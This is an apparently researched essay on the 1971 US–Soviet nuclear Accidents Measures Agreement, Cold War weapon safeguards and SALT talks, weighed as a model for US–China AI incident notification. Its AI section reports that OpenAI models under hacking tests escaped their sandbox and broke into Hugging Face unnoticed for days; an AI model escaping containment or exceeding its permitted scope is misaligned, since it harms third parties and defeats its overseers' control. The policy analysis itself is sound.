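# The 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement as a model for AI incident notification

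## What the 1971 agreement was, and why it is raised for AI

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War is a pact that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Washington on 30 September 1971. Arms control specialists also call it the Accidents Measures Agreement. It took effect the same day, has no end date and limits no weapons. Its nine articles commit each government to guard its own nuclear weapons against accident and misuse, and to tell the other quickly about certain events that might look like the start of a war. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two countries began in November 1969.

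People who work on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in the 1971 agreement. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed that Washington and Beijing sign a similar "AI Incidents Measures Agreement". In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement appeals as a model largely because it specifies both for nuclear weapons, though it is less clear whether the same terms would suit AI.

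### The danger the agreement addressed

The fear in 1971 was that a nuclear war could start without either government choosing it. The U.S. Department of State's account of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* lists technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorised action as possible causes. A warhead might explode in an accident, a crew might fire without orders, or a radar might show missiles where there were none. In each case the other country would see an explosion or a track on a screen and would have to guess the cause.

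It would have to guess quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to shore might take half as long. Detecting the attack, reaching the president and passing an order to the missile crews would all take up some of that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

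The short time mattered so much because a government could choose to fire its own missiles on a warning of attack, before any enemy warhead had landed. Strategists call this launch on warning. Missiles in silos are easy targets, so a government that waits may lose them. But the warning may be false, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

American officials argued about launch on warning for decades. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, traces a rudimentary ability to do it to the early 1960s, when a new radar network began to give fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and other leaders, and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. Yet by one witness's account, McNamara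 was furious when a general used launch on warning to justify a new satellite system, and said the United States would never do it while he and President Kennedy held office. Satellites of that kind went into service in the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times, and by the end of the decade a version of it was in the US war plan.

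Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis because of false alarms. Harold Brown, a member of the American SALT delegation who later became Secretary of Defense, thought it useful because the Soviet Union would see attacking the missiles as risky and unattractive if it believed they might be launched before its own arrived. The debate continues, and the Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of prompt launch say a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That is a fair point, but it assumes the president has some reason to doubt the signal, which a message from the other capital could supply.

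Records on Soviet planning are scarce, but the National Security Archive suggests that Moscow also had some ability to launch under attack by the early 1980s. China may be developing a similar ability. The Indian newspaper The Tribune reported that the Pentagon describes a Chinese "early-warning counterstrike" posture that resembles launch on warning.

### Four duties and a hotline

Set against a danger of this size, the main duties are modest:

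- Each government must maintain its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.
- It must tell the other at once about an accident or other unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.
- It must tell the other at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, in a way that could lead to war.
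- It must announce in advance any planned missile launch that will pass beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The duty about warning systems is the strangest of these, because it requires a government alarmed by something it has detected but cannot explain to notify the rival it suspects.

The agreement relies mainly on the hotline for urgent messages. The two governments had set up this direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after finding ordinary diplomatic communication much too slow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Ruhl retells Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's memory that his embassy handed its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope he went straight to the telegraph office.

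The hotline began as a link between teleprinters, machines that type out messages arriving by wire, in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Hotline Agreements*. It was never a red telephone on the president's desk. The two countries chose text over voice because leaders on a telephone would have depended on hurried interpreters, while a written message gave them time to read and think. The link cut the time for direct contact between leaders from hours to minutes.

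Sending a message took a few minutes, plus time for decoding and translation, which would still use up much of a ten-minute decision window. There is reason to doubt that a teleprinter message could have stopped a launch once warning screens showed an attack. The hotline's known uses were in slower crises. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two sides used it almost two dozen times, with Washington using it partly to keep Moscow from misreading US fleet movements in the Mediterranean. FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), in *Hot Line Agreements*, counts this as proof of the link's value. It also records that the concern about nuclear accidents that led to the 1971 agreement raised doubts about whether the link would survive and keep working in an emergency. The two governments therefore signed a companion agreement on the same day to add satellite circuits, which only began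 operating in January 1978.

Specialists class both the hotline and the 1971 agreement as confidence-building measures, meaning steps that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their weapons or technology. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines such measures as voluntary and non-binding. The 1971 agreement fits that definition loosely, since its parties formally "undertake" to notify each other. But the text provides for no inspectors or penalties, so each government depended on the other's willingness to notify it. Lonergan puts the new US–China channel for AI in the same class and notes that it also lacks enforcement and verification. She advises judging it by whether it reduces misunderstanding, because it was never going to restrain either country's AI.

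### What an AI incident is

The argument for applying these duties to AI starts from a similar fear of misreading. American and Chinese experts in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, or launch a military cyber operation, and leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A hotline would let the first government say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.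 Saying that it is still under investigation could be very useful, because a government can do so before it knows the cause.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Specialists disagree about how serious the harm must be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events that cause or nearly cause harm to people, property, the environment, rights or the public interest. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, include only sudden events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The narrower definition seems better for messages between governments, because recipients would soon stop reading reports that covered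 every faulty chatbot.

Malfunction is the type closest to a nuclear accident. Ruhl imagines an American military drone that breaks down, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would want Chinese commanders to know that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a system that works as designed to cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes how people have already used general-purpose AI to spread election disinformation in the United States and elsewhere. That is an incident under the paper's broad definition, but probably not under the one Karson and Koh propose. They mean something more like a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries at once.

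Stealing a model means stealing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. Karson and Koh give the example of a non-state group that steals a leading model's weights, after which copies spread across the world's networks and no one can retrieve them. Distillation, a milder practice, is often called theft too. It means asking a rival's model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers, without taking the rival's weights. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

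Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. In the clearest public example, from July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

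The systems most likely to cause such incidents are AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. As of December 2026, they can write and run software, work in groups, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They can also find unknown flaws in other people's systems and combine them to break in. KQED reported that the July intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Developers have since released stronger models.

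### Four questions for each duty

Whether the 1971 duty to notify can transfer to AI depends on whether the responsible party knows of the event, whether the other side can check for itself, whether giving notice benefits the party that gives it, and whether the notice can arrive in time to matter.

A government will usually know that one of its missiles has left its silo. OpenAI did not at first know that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face itself noticed and stopped. "Incidents are detected too late" is a headline finding of The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). A company may also know of an incident when its government does not, because private companies train most of the leading AI models, whereas the warheads in 1971 were held by the armed forces of the governments that made the agreement.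 Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is still underdeveloped in both the United States and China.

In 1971, governments could independently check at least some events. Radar and infrared satellites detect missile launches, so a government that lied about a launch or kept quiet risked exposure. An AI failure inside a company's own network, however, may leave no evidence that outsiders can see. By late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED observed that silence from other developers, including Chinese ones, does not show that they had no failures.

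Governments had a strong incentive to disclose nuclear accidents, since staying silent about a stray missile might provoke a retaliatory strike. Some AI incidents create a similar incentive. If a runaway American system were attacking Chinese military networks, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered it. In many other cases the incentive is weaker, because a government that reports a stolen model reveals a weakness, and a company that admits to losing control of one invites lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The Future Society lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among its main findings. The incentive may disappear when a state is a suspect. The September accusations about distillation, for example, alleged that the Chinese government may have known about it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).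 Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by states from the channel for similar reasons.

Time is the hardest of the four to generalise about, because AI incidents run at different speeds. A stolen model may do damage over months, while two automated cyber defences could escalate against each other before a person has read the first alert. The existing links between Washington and Beijing are too slow for the fast cases. Karson and Koh report that the telephone line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials will not talk to American counterparts in a crisis until their top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

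## Nuclear accidents and each side's own safeguards, 1950s to 1969

Crews kept the plutonium or uranium capsule of an early American nuclear bomb apart from the rest of the weapon until they prepared it for use, so a bomb that fell from an aircraft without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began to replace these bombs with sealed-pit weapons, which have the nuclear material built in, surrounded by high explosive. These suited the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, because it wanted part of its fleet armed and ready at all times. But a crash of a bomber carrying them would involve complete nuclear weapons.

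The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion was negligible. They counted four separate control mechanisms that all had to operate before a sealed-pit weapon could detonate. In August 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, were less confident. A 1959 study, apparently drafted by the Sandia physicist Carl Carlson, concluded that absolute safety was impossible as long as the weapons had to be ready for war.

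### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* puts each bomb's power at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The first bomb went through its normal arming sequence, much as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. As the aircraft tore apart, it pulled out the safing pins that kept the bomb's generator from supplying power. The parachute opened, which set off several further steps, including starting a battery. The bomb landed almost intact. Two Sandia reports released by the National Security Archive (2022) confirm that it did not explode because its Arm/Safe switch was set to "safe".

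The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The bomb hit the ground in free fall, and the impact turned the Arm/Safe switch to the "armed" position but also damaged the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed to detonate.

Defense Secretary McNamara later said that only the failure of two wires to cross had averted a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). The switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended, but the break-up of the aircraft had defeated several other protections at once, so the controls were less independent than the Joint Chiefs had supposed. The second bomb showed that a crash could move the switch too.

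Five years later, in January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven crew members died. By most accounts the high explosive went off in two of the bombs, though the National Security Archive puts the number at three. The explosions spread plutonium over the area. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took months to find and recover it.

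The design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion at Palomares. To start a chain reaction, the high explosive has to squeeze the nuclear core evenly from all sides, so its detonators have to fire within a tiny fraction of a second of each other. A crash or fire is likely to set off the explosive at only one point, which squeezes the core unevenly and breaks it apart. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if such an explosion produces no significant nuclear yield. They eventually set the standard at less than a one-in-a-million chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT. One-point safety does not prevent contamination, however.

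On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and all four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. The bomber was there to monitor Thule's radar station, which was built to detect Soviet missiles. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 overhead around the clock so that, if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear explosion from one of the bombs could have destroyed both the station and the aircraft, giving headquarters good reason to suspect a Soviet attack. The Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert soon after the crash.

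Missiles had accidents as well. In December 1964, technicians checking the electronics of a Minuteman missile in a South Dakota silo repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which fired one of the missile's small rockets. The blast knocked the missile's nose section loose, and it fell 75 feet to the silo floor with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside. Investigators found no sign that the fall had activated any of the warhead's electrical parts. They worried more that static electricity from the crane might set something off during the recovery. Workers lifted the nose section out in a nylon cargo net. The Sandia report on the accident recommended that the weapons laboratories send experts at the first sign of trouble, even if the Air Force had not asked for them.

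### What is known of Soviet accidents

The Soviet Union has no comparable public record. Secrecy is certainly one reason, and a different way of storing warheads may be another. In October 1960 a long-range missile with no nuclear warhead exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan during preparations for a test. It killed scores of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and did not give Soviet citizens an official account until 1989.

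In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with its whole crew and three nuclear missiles. Moscow did not announce the loss. Soviet ships searched for the wreck but did not find it, while the US Navy located it with the help of underwater listening equipment. Washington did not disclose the find either, and in 1974 the CIA secretly raised part of the hull.

American officials were secretive too. They would neither confirm nor deny where they kept nuclear weapons abroad, and while the Navy was searching for the missing bomb off Palomares, Air Force press officers had to call it "the thing that is not a bomb". Most of the technical detail about Goldsboro came out decades later. But the American crashes happened where journalists, farmers and foreign governments could see the wreckage, and researchers could later obtain the files under freedom of information law. The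 shorter list of known Soviet accidents therefore does not show that Soviet weapons were safer.

### Locks, pairs of people and sensors

The Arm/Safe switch protected against accidents but offered little protection against a person determined to use the weapon. This had become a serious concern by 1960, because the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American inspectors visiting a German airfield found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry told them he would shoot the pilot if he decided to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

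Agnew's laboratory, Los Alamos, worked with Sandia on the permissive action link, a more dependable safeguard that locks a nuclear weapon so it can't be used without an authorising code. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO countries until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (NSAM 160) on 6 June 1962.

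In an attached memorandum, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described four aims a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought the fourth was out of reach until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

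The first locks were quite crude. On bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles, an electromechanical lock kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, a part the weapon needed in order to work. To use such a bomb, a crew would have to:

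- receive the combination from whoever held it;
- open the lock and uncover the socket;
- take the arming plug from a safe designed to destroy its contents if anyone broke in;
- insert the plug, after which the normal arming steps could begin.

Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready as before, but most of the extra protection against the officer would be lost. Keeping the number at a distant headquarters would tighten control, but the weapon would be useless if the message containing the number did not arrive.

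Wiesner put the cost of the full programme at $23.4 million and expected completion in August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority. The work took much longer than expected. When two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no locks.

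The order did not cover the long-range missiles based in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on those until officials had seen a feasibility report. Minuteman missiles did eventually get coded controls, but Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later said that the Air Force had for years set the code to eight zeros, which would have given almost no protection against the crews. The Air Force has denied his account.

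Later versions of the lock were harder to defeat. Designers realised that a thief could wire around a lock attached to the outside of the circuitry, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon. They also limited the number of wrong guesses at the code, and made some weapons disable themselves permanently when anyone tampered with them.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and any step towards using one requires at least two people, each able to see what the other is doing. The Strategic Air Command already had a two-man policy in 1959, and a Sandia report of October 1961 recommended that no single individual should have access to a weapon. Engineers then built the rule into equipment. They gave bombers a second arming switch, mounted apart from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. For some combination locks,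 two people each knew half the number. The rule gives strong protection against one disturbed or disloyal person, weaker protection against two who collude, and none in a crash.

Environmental sensing devices hold an electrical circuit open until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use, regardless of who is handling it. A missile warhead in flight undergoes strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. The circuit closes only after the sensor detects those conditions, so a warhead that is dropped or stolen stays unarmed. The idea seems to suit missiles better than bombs, because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one released over a target. Sandia's engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

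Soviet leaders seem to have relied more on custody of the warheads in these years. In Cuba in 1962, Soviet forces stored the nuclear warheads separately from the missiles, and the local commander, General Issa Pliev, could not release them on his own authority. In September, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, received a draft order that would have given Pliev some discretion, but did not sign it. During the crisis, Malinovsky sent two cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission.

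Storing warheads apart from missiles gives much of the same protection as a coded lock, since a rebellious missile crew has no nuclear warhead to fire. But reuniting them takes time, and the Soviets did not separate the weapons at sea. Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo, and historians still argue about how close one captain came to using his. Soviet forces also began to keep more missiles ready with their warheads attached. They later fitted coded locks, though the timing and design of these are much less clear than for the American locks.

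### Letting Moscow learn about the locks

Kennedy's order was secret, but the government was content for Moscow to hear about the new locks in general terms. In December 1962, six months after the order and two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about them at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. His talk, later printed as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*, presented such measures as restraint that the United States could exercise on its own, without a treaty.

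Washington stood to gain from helping Moscow put better locks on its nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans just as surely as an ordered one. It could also gain from reassuring Moscow about American weapons, since a government that believes its rival's weapons are under firm control has less reason to panic at one strange event. Soviet leaders were especially worried about West German access to nuclear weapons, so they had reason to welcome American locks on bombs carried by West German aircraft.

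There were also real reasons for caution. Details of a lock might help somebody bypass it. William Stevens, a Sandia engineer who helped write the October 1961 report, was already worried that the military's own manuals explained the weapons too thoroughly, and he wanted fewer people to have those manuals. As Wiesner had pointed out, if weapons needed a number from headquarters, an enemy who knew where the numbers were and how they were sent would know what to destroy first. And any frank account of why the locks were necessary would have revealed how poor the earlier arrangements had been.

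McNaughton's approach avoided most of these problems because the principle was useful without the design. Soviet engineers did not need American circuit diagrams to apply the idea that a weapon should not work without a code held elsewhere. The principles behind AI safeguards may be harder to share without revealing the details. The speech's effect is hard to judge. There is little public evidence that it influenced Soviet designs, and Soviet engineers could have thought of a coded lock themselves. Moscow also could not verify from a speech that the American locks existed or had secure codes.

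### Why safeguards were not enough

The accidents of the 1960s led American officials to review their safety standards. The new target was a risk of accidental nuclear detonation no greater than one in a million per year, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s engineers found that they could not prove they met this target, and meeting it would still have left some risk. In Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain its own safeguards. This could make an accident less likely, but it could not help the other government interpret one.

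Carlson's 1959 study had already described the worst case, in which "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". An explosion over North Carolina in 1961 would have looked the same from outside whether the bomb was Soviet or American. The American government might not have understood its own accident quickly. Carlson had struggled to get accident data from the armed services, and one of his two main recommendations was a channel for the Defense Department to report every nuclear accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the weapons.

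The two governments had a hotline from 1963, but neither had promised to use it after an accident. When the Soviet submarine K-129 disappeared in 1968, the Soviet government did not ask what the United States knew, and US officials did not volunteer that they had found the wreck. Some Soviet naval officers came to believe that an American submarine had rammed K-129.

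## Negotiating the agreement within the SALT talks, 1969 to 1971

Negotiations over strategic weapons gave the two governments a chance to make such a promise. President Johnson announced in July 1968 that they would hold talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month halted the plan, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. Russian Life (2007) describes the first session, which ended on 22 December, as a private exchange that gave each side a better idea of the other's views. The main negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970 and then alternated between the two cities.

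According to the U.S. Department of State, delegates in the early SALT sessions discussed accidental war alongside the main negotiations and found enough shared concern to think an agreement possible. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the published American records of SALT lists accidental attacks as the subject of an early 1970 conversation between Ambassador Dobrynin and Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation and directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

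Smith's Soviet counterpart was Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, served on Smith's delegation and handled some of its informal contacts with Semenov's delegation. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, often bypassed both delegations by talking privately with Dobrynin. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the same records calls the messages between Smith and Kissinger "a dialogue of miscommunication". A message Kissinger sent Smith in July 1970 dealt partly with accidental attacks. According to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, an aide warned Kissinger that the draft gave Smith very few details. Kissinger revised the draft heavily, so the final message may have been more detailed.

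In the main talks, the Soviet Union was most interested in limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. The United States would accept ABM limits only together with limits on offensive missiles, because it feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy its own in their silos. On accidents, the United States wanted a fairly technical arrangement for notification, while the Soviet Union wanted a political agreement that also dealt with attacks by other countries. Their nuclear forces were roughly equal, so neither government had to bargain from obvious weakness, and détente, the easing of tension between them, gave both a reason to want visible results.

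### Semenov's list

Semenov set out the Soviet position in late April 1970. According to a telegram from Smith, quoted in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), Semenov wanted the two governments to take measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, some jointly and some individually. He also wanted them to agree on what to do if such a launch took place, and on how to reduce the danger that a "provocative attack by a third party" would start a war between them. His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol.

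Patrol limits would have kept submarines away from the other side's coast, where their missiles leave the least time to judge a warning. But the limits would also have restricted the weapons hardest for an enemy to find and destroy, and neither government could probably have checked compliance without tracking the other's submarines. The final agreement has no such limits.

American officials were also wary of Semenov's word "jointly". Before Smith replied in May, Washington had him change his draft so that nobody could read it as an offer to set up joint systems against accidental or unauthorised launches. Under the signed agreement, each government maintains its own safeguards.

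This happened during a bad week for US–Soviet relations. American troops entered Cambodia at the end of April, and on 6 May Semenov harshly criticised the US proposals on strategic weapons. Smith told Nixon that this criticism was about the least one could expect, and took it as evidence that the Soviets were still serious about SALT.

### The exchange on launch on warning

A dispute about launch on warning grew out of an argument over missiles with several warheads. On 27 April Semenov proposed a ban on producing these missiles and denied that they made deterrence more effective. He said that people who thought so considered only fixed silos and overlooked submarines and aircraft. He added that, with early-warning systems, an attacker might find the silos empty because the missiles "would already be in flight". *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973) uses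 the delegation's telegrams to trace what followed.

Smith responded to the remark on 12 May, asking whether Semenov meant that a government should plan to launch its long-range missiles solely on "the possibly fallible reading of signals" from its warning systems. He said that would seem inconsistent with any real concern about accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack partly so that it would never have to launch on warning.

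Smith's argument was good. Coded locks and two-person rules can stop a launch that no leader has ordered, but not one that a leader validly orders because of a false radar warning. A policy of launching on warning makes that mistake more likely.

General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior Soviet officer on the delegation, advised Semenov not to answer at once. He later complained in private to his American counterpart, General Royal Allison, that the Americans should never have raised the question, since Allison, as a military man, ought to know the answer. Allison denied knowing it. Ogarkov then claimed that Soviet forces had been applying training doctrine they had found in American manuals.

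The American delegation concluded that the Soviets might honestly but wrongly believe that the United States had a policy of launch on warning. This would explain why they seemed unmoved by American worries about vulnerable silos, since under such a policy the missiles would be launched before an attack reached them. The delegation saw some advantage in leaving Moscow unsure, and some bargaining leverage in hinting that an unrestrained arms race might push Washington towards such a policy. But it thought the misunderstanding was dangerous and recommended correcting it.

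Semenov answered on 15 May that his remark had nothing to do with accidental or unauthorised launches. He added that Melvin Laird, the US Secretary of Defense, had just told a Senate subcommittee about suggestions the previous year that the United States adopt launch on warning. Smith replied on 19 May that the suggestions had come from private individuals and members of Congress, and that the administration had not considered them. He quoted Laird's view that launch on warning was "a very dangerous strategy", and said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification. Another Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, later told Garthoff that his side considered the matter closed.

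Lambert records no Soviet statement in return. The American assurance described only the views of current officials and was not binding. According to Blair, American missile crews were practising launch on warning within a few years. Ogarkov may have been deflecting an awkward question, but his suspicion was plausible. Neither government gave up launch on warning in the 1971 agreement, so the duty to report unexplained warnings had to work between two governments that might still launch missiles in response to such a warning.

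### Joint action against a third power

The concern about a provocative attack by a third country may have been genuine. Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party's attack draws two larger powers into fighting each other. If a single missile had exploded on Soviet territory and nobody knew who had fired it, Moscow might well have blamed the United States. A promise to consult before retaliating would have been useful in that case.

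Semenov went well beyond consultation in a note he handed Smith at a concert in Vienna in the summer of 1970. According to Kissinger's memoirs, the note proposed joint steps to prevent a provocative attack or, if it was too late for that, joint retaliation against the guilty country. Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation* from 9 July records him telling Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts.

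American officials suspected that the country in question was China. The Soviet Union and China had fought along their border in 1969, and China had been testing nuclear weapons since 1964. The CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* concluded that Moscow turned to SALT only after calming that conflict, and feared that American overtures to China would turn Chinese strength against the Soviet Union. A joint promise to punish provocations would have eased this fear by committing Washington to the Soviet side in advance. The index to the SALT records lists three White House documents from 1970 that connect provocative attacks with China.

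The evidence about Soviet motives comes mainly from the American side, though. Kissinger gives a reason for caution in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, a later collection of both countries' records, where he recalls former Secretary of State Dean Acheson's remark that nobody comes off second best in his own memorandum of a conversation. He notes that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 to 1971 mention China less often than his own do and show little of the insistent concern about it that Kissinger recorded. He suggests this may be because the two men were writing for different superiors.

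On 9 July Kissinger told Dobrynin that the technical means of notification should not cause any undue problem, but that the political side of the Soviet proposals implied a significant change in the international order that had developed since the Second World War. He said that anything so important belonged at a higher level than SALT. He repeated his earlier suggestion of high-level talks on fundamental issues, but Dobrynin avoided the question.

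The refusal also protected Nixon's plans for China. On 1 July, about a week before this conversation, Nixon had told a television interviewer that he saw the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing as a way to make the Soviet Union more manageable. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, he was in no hurry to reach détente with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first. An agreement that even looked like an anti-Chinese alliance would probably have ruined that approach.

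Some US officials were more willing to keep Moscow informed. Sonnenfeldt (1969), in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*, told Kissinger that Smith and another SALT delegate, Llewellyn Thompson, wanted to tell Dobrynin, before the public found out, that US–Chinese talks were resuming. Under President Johnson, the State Department had regularly given Dobrynin detailed records of such talks to calm Soviet suspicions.

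America's allies were a further difficulty, because Britain and France also had nuclear weapons and a promise of joint action against a third power could in principle have applied to them. Even if Soviet leaders never intended that, European governments could reasonably have objected to the two largest nuclear powers deciding together what counted as a provocation.

Moscow gave way on the clause quickly. Dobrynin told Kissinger that the delegation in Vienna had written the note and that he had doubted its wisdom himself, fearing people would read too much into it. He said the clause would not be an obstacle if Washington wanted an agreement without it. He also said that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for the Soviet Union, which seems somewhat at odds with his readiness to drop it. Perhaps the clause was a probe that Moscow had always expected to withdraw.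 The signed agreement contains no promise of joint action against anyone.

### Two working groups

Once the alliance idea was set aside, the remaining work was mostly technical. The delegations set up two special working groups. One worked on what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident to reduce uncertainty and misunderstanding. The other looked for ways to improve the hotline, since a duty to notify immediately would be of little use if the message could not get through.

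American work on the hotline dates back to an 8 December 1970 meeting of the Verification Panel, the senior committee that reviewed technical questions for SALT. According to the minutes in the National Security Council's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), Kissinger explained that the link had two routes, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a radio circuit relayed through Tangier. He called the system relatively slow and dependent on third countries. It had only one terminal in the United States, so damage there could cut it off, and the Americans did not know how many terminals the Soviets had.

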